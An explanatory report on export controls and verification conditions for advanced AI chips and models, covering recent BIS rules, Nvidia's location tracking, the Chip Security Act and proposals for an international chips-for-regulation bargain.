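# Conditioning access to AI chips and models on verified end use

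## What it means to make access conditional

Conditional access means supplying advanced AI chips and models only as long as the buyer meets stated terms and someone can check that it does. It lies between selling to anyone who pays and refusing to sell. The supplier can be a company, such as the chip designer Nvidia or an AI model developer, or the government that decides what the company may export. Governments take an interest because these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same chips can train a model to read medical scans or to identify targets from the air.

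Suppose a firm in the Malaysian state of Johor wants to buy 4,000 of the most advanced AI chips from an American seller for its data centre, so that it can rent out computing time. Since November 2026, a sale like this has needed a US export licence because US officials see a risk that chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil will end up elsewhere, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The seller and the licensing officials both have to decide what to ask the firm and how to tell whether its answers are true.

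Asking buyers about end use is easier than verifying their answers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that sellers collect a risky-looking buyer's legal name and registration number, its parent companies and ultimate owners, its directors, the address where the chips will be located, the intended use of the chips, and a signed assurance that no military or weapons work is involved. Any of those answers could be false, or they could all be true on the day of the sale and false six months later, when the seller has long been paid and the chips are running somewhere else, such as Johor.

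American documents on such sales use a different vocabulary because, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices dual-use exports, now refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" in its announcement of the November rule (BIS 2026), meaning the same chips. The order left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and some agencies still use the older term.

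### The parts of a scheme

A conditional scheme has six parts: the good supplied, the condition, the evidence, the body that checks, the consequence of a breach, and the way back to good standing. In the Johor case, the good is the 4,000 chips. The condition might be that they stay in that building and that no tenant does work for a foreign army. The evidence could be inventory logs, rental records, or signals from the chips themselves. BIS, the exporter, or an outside auditor could do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald expect private parties to do much of this work because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. However, the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors. The consequence of a breach could range from a lost follow-on order to a criminal charge.

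The conditions of a single licence can rest on evidence of very different strength. Under a January 2026 BIS rule on exports of certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must review every shipment before export, and the company that receives the chips must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The laboratory review provides far stronger evidence than the customer screening. The laboratory has the hardware in front of it and no stake in what the buyer does next. The screening happens abroad, after delivery, and the company doing it earns money from each customer it approves.

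Some conditions have hardly any evidence behind them. In the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer engineer Ansari (2026) found that US chip controls assume somebody can confirm the user and the use after the sale, notice chips passing through third countries, and stop a barred company from renting equivalent computing power. Ansari also found that the controls themselves supply none of these abilities. Avellar and Grunewald say verification must provide enough information to determine "with a high degree of confidence" whether a violation has occurred, and they treat enforcement separately. If a check finds a missing server, somebody still has to investigate and then penalise the buyer.

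It is easy to draft a scheme without a way for buyers to regain their standing after a breach. If they can never regain it, they have no reason to admit or repair the breach, but if they can regain it too easily, they have little reason to avoid one. BIS offers a route back for foreign firms on its Unverified List, which it keeps for firms whose credentials it could not confirm. A firm can come off the list once BIS confirms them. Firms can also build up standing in advance. In 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to data centres, so that those meeting the security requirements up front could receive chips under a general authorisation instead of separate licences, according to the trade-law bulletin *Export license exception expanded*. Data centres in the programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. They have an ongoing authorisation to lose, which a one-off buyer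 does not.

### From designer to tenant

The Johor firm may never deal with the company that designed its chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them. Many others go first to server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, which build them into servers. Some server builders sell to the final customer themselves, and some sell through distributors. The few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to final customers. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. A data centre at the end of this chain installs the servers and rents time on them to tenants, who may have customers of their own.

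Each handover gives someone a chance to refuse, but some are better placed to do so than others. The designer decides who gets chips at all, but it might not learn the Johor firm's name when the sale goes through a reseller in Singapore. The licensing government can stop a shipment, provided the paperwork names the real destination. A small reseller knows its customer best, but it also has the most to lose, relative to its size, by turning away a large order. The data centre is the only party that deals with tenants day to day.

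Legal responsibility also weakens as chips are resold. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised place, user or use. This gives sellers a reason not to investigate. BIS has tried to close that gap with guidance that sellers must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs and may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing what they want the chips for. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but to enforce that liability, American officials have to collect a fine from a company abroad or extradite somebody.

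Avellar and Grunewald think an auditor could not follow the paper trail of every chip, because it would run through several jurisdictions and into the private records of foreign companies. They would therefore confine document checks mainly to direct sales by US companies and their overseas subsidiaries. The paper trail ends early for chips that pass through resellers, which is where a careful smuggler would want to buy.

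### Sold, rented, hosted and open

A supplier's ability to enforce its terms depends a lot on what it supplies. Once a seller has delivered a chip, it can refuse further orders, withhold repairs and software updates, or report the buyer to the authorities, but the chip goes on working. Governments also find it awkward to restrict chips that have already been delivered. In 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers companies run from China wherever they take delivery, but it also told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Engineers have proposed building control after sale into the hardware, with functions that report a chip's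 location or limit what it will do.

Rented computing is a service that the provider can cut off immediately. Providers also see more than a chip seller does. They already record, for billing, how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how the machines connect to each other, and how much power they draw. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today, but notes that each provider sees only its own customers, so a tenant can spread its work over several providers. In the Johor sale, the Malaysian data centre can cut off a tenant, but the American chip seller cannot. The seller can only make the data centre's treatment of tenants a term of the sale, and then find some way of knowing whether the data centre complies. This is why the January rule on China requires the receiving company to screen its customers.

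A hosted model stays on computers its developer controls, and users send it requests and get answers back. The developer can suspend one account without affecting the others. It can also read the requests, or have software read them, whereas a company that rents out chips usually sees how much a tenant computes but not what the computation is about. The developer cannot take back answers it has already given, and a suspended user can try to return under another name.

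An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that make it work. The developer can attach terms of use and later take down the download page, but people can keep running the copies they already have. Any enforceable condition on the model itself therefore has to come before release. After release, companies that sell or rent chips can still limit who runs very large models, which need a rack of advanced chips, but they can't limit who runs small models on an ordinary laptop.

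Ansari gives three reasons why regulators target computing power ahead of data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, since large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since a seller can keep advanced chips from particular people. It is quantifiable, since one can count operations. A model that anyone can copy is far less excludable. BIS created an export category for model weights in a January 2025 rule, but it announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the category in November 2026. Conditions on models therefore now come mostly from the companies that develop them, while conditions on chips come from governments as well as companies.

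### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald split verification into three tasks: checking a chip's end location (where it is), its end user (who controls or rents it), and its end use (what that person or company does with it). A check on one provides little information about the other two. Confirming that chips are where they should be, for example, does little to establish who is using them or for what.

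Checking a chip's location is not enough to identify its user. Suppose the Johor firm turns out to be a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The sale would need a licence even if every chip were in the declared hall with a serial number matching the invoice, because US controls apply based on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chip is. An inspector counting servers would find nothing wrong, but someone checking ownership records elsewhere might discover the parent company.

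Now suppose the Johor firm does belong to the Malaysian family it named, and its largest tenant is a drug-research company with a real laboratory, staff and published accounts. The tenant declared that it would train models to predict how molecules bind, and for most of the week it does. At weekends, under a consulting contract, it trains an image-recognition model for a foreign military intelligence service. The location, owner and tenant are all as declared, but the use is not, and inspecting the building or the company register would not reveal this. The simplest check on use, comparing what a customer says it does with its line of business, would find nothing wrong, since a drug-research company has good reason to buy a lot of computing. To catch this tenant, someone would have to inspect the computing work itself, which the tenant would resist for legitimate commercial reasons.

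The three tasks also differ in timing. A seller can check a buyer's ownership before shipping, but Avellar and Grunewald note that this kind of screening does not work as continuing surveillance. Location is worth checking repeatedly because chips can move. Use can change overnight without any chip moving or company changing hands. The November rule is meant to account for this by also covering later changes of use, whoever holds the chips by then.

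### Four questions that decide the matter

Whether conditional access is worthwhile depends first on whether the supplier can verify the customer's conduct, since otherwise it has only the customer's promise to comply. The Johor example suggests that the answer may differ for location, user and use.

Avellar and Grunewald admit that a determined buyer can get round every method they describe. They argue that a check is still worthwhile if it makes cheating slower and more expensive, and that combining several imperfect checks adds to the cost. This is persuasive for a small broker working on a margin, but less so for a state-backed buyer, which may be quite willing to pay extra. How much evasion matters also depends on how many chips get through and how many a dangerous project needs. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need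 very many.

A third uncertainty is whether suppliers follow through. A seller loses revenue when it cuts off a buyer, and its government may lose a friendly relationship with the buyer's government. If the Johor firm expects a violation to bring only a warning and then another shipment, it will treat the conditions as a formality, however good the inspections are.

The final question is whether the supplier's leverage lasts. Leverage is the harm a supplier can do to a buyer by withholding supply, and it shrinks as the buyer's alternatives improve. Only a few companies can now make the most advanced chips. Ansari argues that this concentration makes controls built into hardware possible, and that it is eroding. One estimate Ansari cites is that building a reliable meter for computation into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the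 new chips to be in use. Ansari says this is on the same order as the time the concentration has left.

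## Conditions already attached to AI chips

The first condition on buyers of American AI chips is that a company needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it takes delivery, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a "Country Group D:5" country. Group D:5 is the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China, which for export purposes covers Hong Kong. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* traces this headquarters test to November 2023, when BIS included it in a control on end users. BIS moved the test to another part of the regulations in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster describes a long period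 in which companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that the headquarters test had applied throughout.

BIS's reprieve for data centres already holding unlicensed chips covers only "bona fide operators", a term BIS has not defined (Holland & Knight, 2026). Operators therefore can't be sure whether the reprieve covers them, or for how long.

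### A licence for five countries

Even if the Johor firm does belong to a Malaysian family, it needs a licence for its 4,000 chips, because Malaysia is one of the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out over diversion risk. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including most of the Gulf states.

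An American company in the same industrial park would not need the licence. The five-country requirement exempts buyers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States, provided the seller reports the transactions. The exemption seems to reflect whom BIS can reach, and not only a concern about chips leaving Malaysia, since thieves and smugglers can take chips from an American-owned building too. American officials can subpoena and fine a parent company in California much more easily than a family firm in Johor.

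Sellers in the region were complaining within two weeks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a report in the trade magazine CRN, quotes Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported more safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region", and said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a whole new layer of compliance. He has a commercial interest in selling servers, and his comments came too early to show how quickly BIS will grant licences for honest buyers.

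### Renting to Chinese companies

The more novel part of the November rule concerns the Johor firm's tenants. For years a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one abroad, since renting involved no hardware shipment to license. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

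The new rule regulates remote access indirectly, by controlling the chips, though some summaries describe it as treating remote access itself as an export. Under a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre providing a significant volume of computing power to companies that fail the headquarters test. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The control covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not separately sold high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.

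"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2024 H200 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is just under 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, or fewer of any newer chip. If the Johor firm's 4,000 chips were H200s, it could rent nearly a fifth of them to a Chinese tenant without a licence under § 744.24. A tenant can still do a lot with 760 chips, though leading AI companies train on far more.

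BIS counts "linked data centers" together to stop an operator from spreading a Chinese customer's work over, say, ten buildings that are each just under the limit. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. The linking test does not cover a tenant who rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies with no network between them. Catching that tenant would take someone who could compare the customer lists of all five.

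The rule also covers later changes of use, so the Johor data centre could open with only Malaysian tenants and still need a licence when it signs a large Chinese one in its second year. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer would have to apply. US export rules usually exempt a foreign product if American parts make up a small enough share of its value. BIS does not allow this exemption when someone knows of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain, so an Nvidia chip built into a Malaysian server would still be controlled.

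For a Chinese tenant, § 744.24 is mostly a condition on the user, although lawyers call it an end-use control and it does concern what a data centre does with its chips. A Chinese drug-discovery firm and a Chinese surveillance company both trigger it at the same number of chips. One exemption depends on what the chips are doing. BIS left out "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same national security threat. This is a sensible concession to a big and fairly harmless trade, but somebody has to know that a tenant's chips are ranking videos and not training a model, which is much harder to establish than where the tenant's parent company is.

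BIS reviews licence applications under § 744.24 case by case, so an operator may get permission to serve a large Chinese customer. An operator must investigate its customers to know whether it needs a licence. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned.

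BIS now also considers ownership when chips are ordered from a contract factory. It already presumed that certain advanced chips ordered this way were data-centre AI chips needing a licence, unless the factory could show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country that would need a licence to buy the finished chip. A Chinese designer therefore can't easily get round the export controls by commissioning an equivalent chip in a third country.

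### What a breach costs

An exporter or operator that breaks the rule after it took effect faces the ordinary penalties of US export law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving intent. On an order the size of the Johor firm's, that could be hundreds of millions of dollars, though BIS might not be able to collect it.

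BIS was gentler with data centres already renting large volumes of computing to Chinese companies. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Because this threat affects an operator's future chip purchases more than the chips it already has, it should work well on companies that plan to expand but poorly on those that have bought all they need. Morrison Foerster call several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier deployments "significant but contestable", so some operators may prefer to challenge them. Shipments already in transit on 19 November have a separate grace period of about a month.

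BIS has also threatened governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, or a lower standing in the US export control system. It could put the foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List, its list of parties that need a licence for American goods, or temporarily ban them from receiving exports. This makes the Malaysian government partly answerable for the Johor firm's tenants, although it signed nothing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports the response of Singapore's ministries, which said they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The ministries were also consulting companies on how the rule would affect business.

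The rule seems to have affected business quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed contracts may only be waiting for a licence, so the figure is better evidence that operators take the rule seriously than of how much computing China has lost. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and keep renting computing abroad for inference (running finished models).

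The rule could still change. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once, and is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be two of the main things industry argues about.

### Selling to China directly

Different terms apply to buyers inside China. BIS used to review applications to sell them advanced chips with a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and similar products there, and on 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips of about that grade, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. The change did not cover newer and faster chips.

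Several of the H200 conditions have little to do with the Chinese buyer. The exporter has to show that American customers have enough supply and that chip factories will not divert capacity from American orders to fill Chinese ones. Exports to China and Macau are also capped at half the volume shipped to US customers, so if Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s at home, it could send them at most 300,000. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the cap in TPP instead of units, but the two are equivalent for a single product. Chinese buyers can't breach these terms or benefit under them from good conduct, because the terms limit supply regardless of how buyers behave.

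The laboratory test also raises the price of the chips. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so they must be imported before an American laboratory can test them, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that a 25 percent tariff would presumably apply. The tariff took effect on the same day as the rule.

Under the conditions on conduct, the exporter must confirm that no barred party will have access to the chips, "even remotely or after the sale", in the words of Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It must also confirm that the chips will not serve restricted military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes. BIS can examine some paperwork on access, because the exporter must send it a description of how the Chinese recipient screens its customers and a list of any intended remote users who are located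 in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that list would include nearly all its customers.

The list of names is probably the most useful of these conditions, because BIS can compare it with its own records and with whatever American intelligence agencies know. But the list covers only the customers a company plans to have when the exporter applies, and a cloud company may sign new ones every week. The evidence for the condition on military use is even weaker, because it is a confirmation from an exporter who will not be on site.

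If the recipient's screening is a sham, BIS can refuse later licences or put it on the Entity List, and can pursue the exporter if the exporter knew about it. But the chips already delivered would stay in China. BIS therefore has most of its influence over a Chinese buyer before the first shipment and between later ones, which is a reason to license in small batches.

### Approval in advance

A data centre that expects to buy chips repeatedly may prefer to get approval from BIS once, through the validated end-user programme. The inventory logs that the programme requires are evidence of where the chips are, and the vetting is evidence about the user. An operator that breaks the terms can lose its approval and have to wait for individual licences instead. That delay would hurt a company in the middle of an expansion, and BIS can impose it without going to court.

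The Diffusion Rule would have relied heavily on this programme. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, updated the data-centre authorisation in January 2025 and planned two grades of approved company, universal and national. Most countries would have had a ceiling on the total computing power they could import. A national operator would have had its own allowance outside its host country's ceiling, and a universal operator's chips would not have counted against the ceiling. Approval would therefore have let companies obtain chips they could not otherwise have bought. BIS never enforced the ceilings, and in November it removed most of the rule.

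Anyone designing a new scheme will face a practical problem that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recognised in its answers to applicants under that one. Different companies may own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, run its digital security and use the computing. BIS wanted the owner of the equipment to apply. That is reasonable, since the owner can lose future deliveries, but the owner may not see what arrives at the loading dock or how the tenant uses the computing. An approval that names one of these companies has to bind the others through private contracts.

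The conditions on sales to the Gulf are harder to examine. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The sales depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), which discusses them alongside the conditions on sales to China. Security requirements are usually meant to keep chips on site and intruders out of the network. Reporting requirements could cover where the chips are, who rents them or what they are used for.

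The terms for China, by contrast, are published in the Federal Register, where a member of Congress or a competitor can read them and ask whether Nvidia has met them. American law generally keeps the contents of individual export licences confidential. If G42 filed a late or incomplete report, the public would probably never learn of it, and neither would the next buyer deciding how seriously to take its own terms. Breaching a licence's terms is an export violation, so BIS has the power to act, but in G42's case it would be acting against a company whose government Washington is courting.

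### Tracking by law and by contract

None of these instruments requires a chip to report its location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to change that. In its original form, the bill would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before export, starting 180 days after enactment. The department could choose among technically feasible methods. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was outside its licensed location, had been diverted to another user, or had been tampered with. The department would also study whether to add further security functions. The core requirement covers location, so a change of user would come to light only if the seller heard about it, and the bill does not directly address use.

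Nvidia has since adopted part of this idea by contract. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Nvidia's tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software estimates location partly from how long signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use its records to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

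Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the requirement was a change of direction for a company that had opposed tighter controls. It came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress. The timing doesn't make the tool less useful, but it is a reason to watch whether Nvidia keeps insisting on it after the hearings. Fleet Intelligence so far covers more than 100,000 of the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia has sold. The requirement is aimed at companies that rent out chips, so it doesn't cover a manufacturer or university that buys chips for its own use.

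The Johor firm rents out chips, so it would have to install the software. The tool would help to show that the 4,000 chips are in Johor, but not who the tenants' parent companies are, which is what § 744.24 depends on. Nvidia says it is applying that rule worldwide as well, and for that it has to rely on customer checks. If a customer breaks its contract, Nvidia can stop selling to it, as any supplier could. The licence that buyers in Malaysia now need may be the more immediate incentive to install the software. Rudometkin said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help customers there get approved, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

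## Two cases for conditions: safer exports and a shared safety bargain

Rudometkin's offer to accept tracking in exchange for approval is a small version of the argument for conditions that has the most support in Washington. Its proponents think a supplier who can check on buyers can sell more chips, to more countries, and lose fewer to smugglers. Other writers, drawing on the nuclear bargain of the 1950s and 1960s, would supply chips only to states that accept inspection and regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Both groups use much of the same engineering research, but the first focuses on buyers like the Johor firm and the second on governments like Malaysia's.

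### Between broad bans and blind sales

BIS faces an "impossible choice", according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing by the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Broad export restrictions hinder smugglers but drive foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, while approving more exports lets more chips leak to China. The briefing proposes making exporters prove where their chips are. BIS could then approve sales to buyers whose chips stay put and spend its limited resources on the rest.

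*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that export controls are blunt because nobody can see what happens after a sale. A smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while officials may need years to uncover it and add it to the Entity List. Washington therefore controls whole categories of chips and groups of countries, so many harmless buyers also have to apply for licences. According to the paper, these broad controls also give foreign firms a reason to design American parts out of their products, which weakens later controls. And as chips and training methods improve, developers need less hardware to reach a dangerous capability, so controls must cover more and more hardware to remain effective.

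This explanation fits Malaysia better than China. Reliable evidence that the Johor firm's chips had stayed put would remove much of BIS's reason for requiring a licence. Washington already knows that chips sold to a Shenzhen cloud company are in China. The dispute there is over whether China should have them at all, which location data can't settle. Even in Johor, location data wouldn't show who the tenants are.

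Dorsey (2026), a former policy analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes a narrower case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Dorsey wants exporters to verify which country a chip is in and report signs of diversion, without handing over customers' data. Dorsey accepts that the checks would be imperfect but argues that they would make smuggling harder, more expensive and easier to detect. Dorsey would add them to the existing export controls and does not propose relaxing those controls in return. The CAIS briefing, by contrast, predicts that American companies will export more. That will happen only if BIS approves more sales in response to better evidence, and an agency blamed for smuggled chips might instead keep the licence requirement and add the tracker.

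### Rewarding chips that can be checked

The CNAS paper deals with this problem by writing the reward into the licensing rules. In its example, BIS would presume in favour of approving chips with secure location verification for countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and presume against approving chips without it. If BIS did the same for Malaysia today, the presumption for or against the Johor firm's application would depend on whether its 4,000 chips had this feature. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to build it, because it could sell those chips in more places. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to develop. The location data would also show BIS which countries and companies were leaking chips, so that it could penalise them without penalising their neighbours.

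CNAS would later extend the scheme to features that make a smuggled chip less useful. A chip with an "offline licence" would use up the licence as it worked, then slow down or stop until the owner got another. A limit on how fast chips exchange data would let a buyer use them for most purposes but not join thousands together to train a large model. CNAS does not support letting anyone switch chips off remotely at will.

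In October 2023, BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models and said it might exempt such chips from the controls. The exemptions that lawyers have highlighted in the November 2026 rule depend on other things, such as whether the buyer has an American parent company. So far, the offer has given chip designers little to work towards.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, apply the same reasoning to what a chip does. They want to put AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that can confirm claims about the work without revealing the data. A developer could prove how much computing went into a model, or that the model had passed a safety test, without showing anyone the model. Companies could also export models that run only on such chips, so that the safeguards travel with them. They compare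 today's AI market to the market for used cars before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because they couldn't tell how worn a car was. In chip exports the buyer is usually the one with something to prove, but the comparison still works for honest buyers. A drug-research company, for example, has good reason to want a cheap way to show that it isn't training models for a foreign army. Odometers can be wound back, and the enclosures could be tampered with too, so they are designed to wipe their secrets and disable the chip if that happens.

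They don't expect companies to develop this technology on their own. They propose a publicly backed programme, lasting about three years and costing about $30 million, to show that the idea works before leaving industry to build it. Even if the programme began now, it would run until about the end of 2029, and data centres would get the chips after that.

Congress is closer to requiring verification than to rewarding it. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a way to tell whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Signals from the chips, on-site audits, and statements from the companies themselves would all count. Dorsey reads the bill as letting exporters choose among these methods, while Rehman (2026), in *Basic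 Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads it as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. If exporters choose, many will presumably pick the cheapest method.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", which doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a data centre could move incriminating equipment off-site before the auditors arrived. The trade argument depends on officials trusting the evidence enough to approve sales they would otherwise refuse, and audits that a smuggler can prepare for would not justify many such sales.

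Industry and lawmakers have disagreed over whether the signals can work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's own staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia didn't comment, but on 30 November it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for overseas neoclouds, which makes the industry's objection to location tracking hard to sustain. Senators are considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee,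 signalled support for adding a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

### Chips in return for regulation

The treaty argument starts from the structure of the chip market. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumes that the most capable models will go on needing far more computing power than their predecessors, and concedes that his plans would make much less sense if they didn't. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. Buyers also have to keep buying, because a stockpile of AI chips falls behind within a few years, whereas a state can store uranium for decades. The supplier can therefore punish a breach simply by withholding the next generation of chips.

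Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to states that comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed to meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. Those standards would cover, for example, risk assessments before large training runs. If Malaysia didn't meet them, the Johor firm would get no chips, even if its owners and tenants were honest. The members could reconsider if Malaysia later complied.

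Belfield proposes a scheme with four phases. In the first, every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. The second phase adds a chain of custody. If the Johor chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so the reseller in Singapore would want proof that it had handed them over. Auditors would check only a random sample of the records and sites, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that a diversion on that scale would probably show up in the sample.

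In the third phase, new chips come with security features, which could include location reporting, limits on networking, and a certificate that the chip has to keep renewing to run properly. In the fourth, members withhold chips from states outside the agency's regime. The first three phases would help enforce export controls even if no treaty followed, which Belfield regards as a strength. Governments could start on them now and decide about the treaty later.

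In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, gives more thought to what the receiving states get. The plan is named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping somebody engineer a pathogen. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries. And they would use tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the other two commitments. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

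Sharing benefits is meant to persuade other countries to accept the conditions. In the podcast *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe said it seemed unrealistic, and in some sense immoral, to expect them to accept American terms with nothing in return. He left open the form of the benefits, which might be subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local languages, cash, or small data centres for inference. He also recognised that a state could collect the benefits and then leave, keeping the chips and model weights. Given that risk, inference centres seem safer to share because they can be much smaller than training centres. A country that left would keep something useful to its economy but would struggle to train a frontier model with it.

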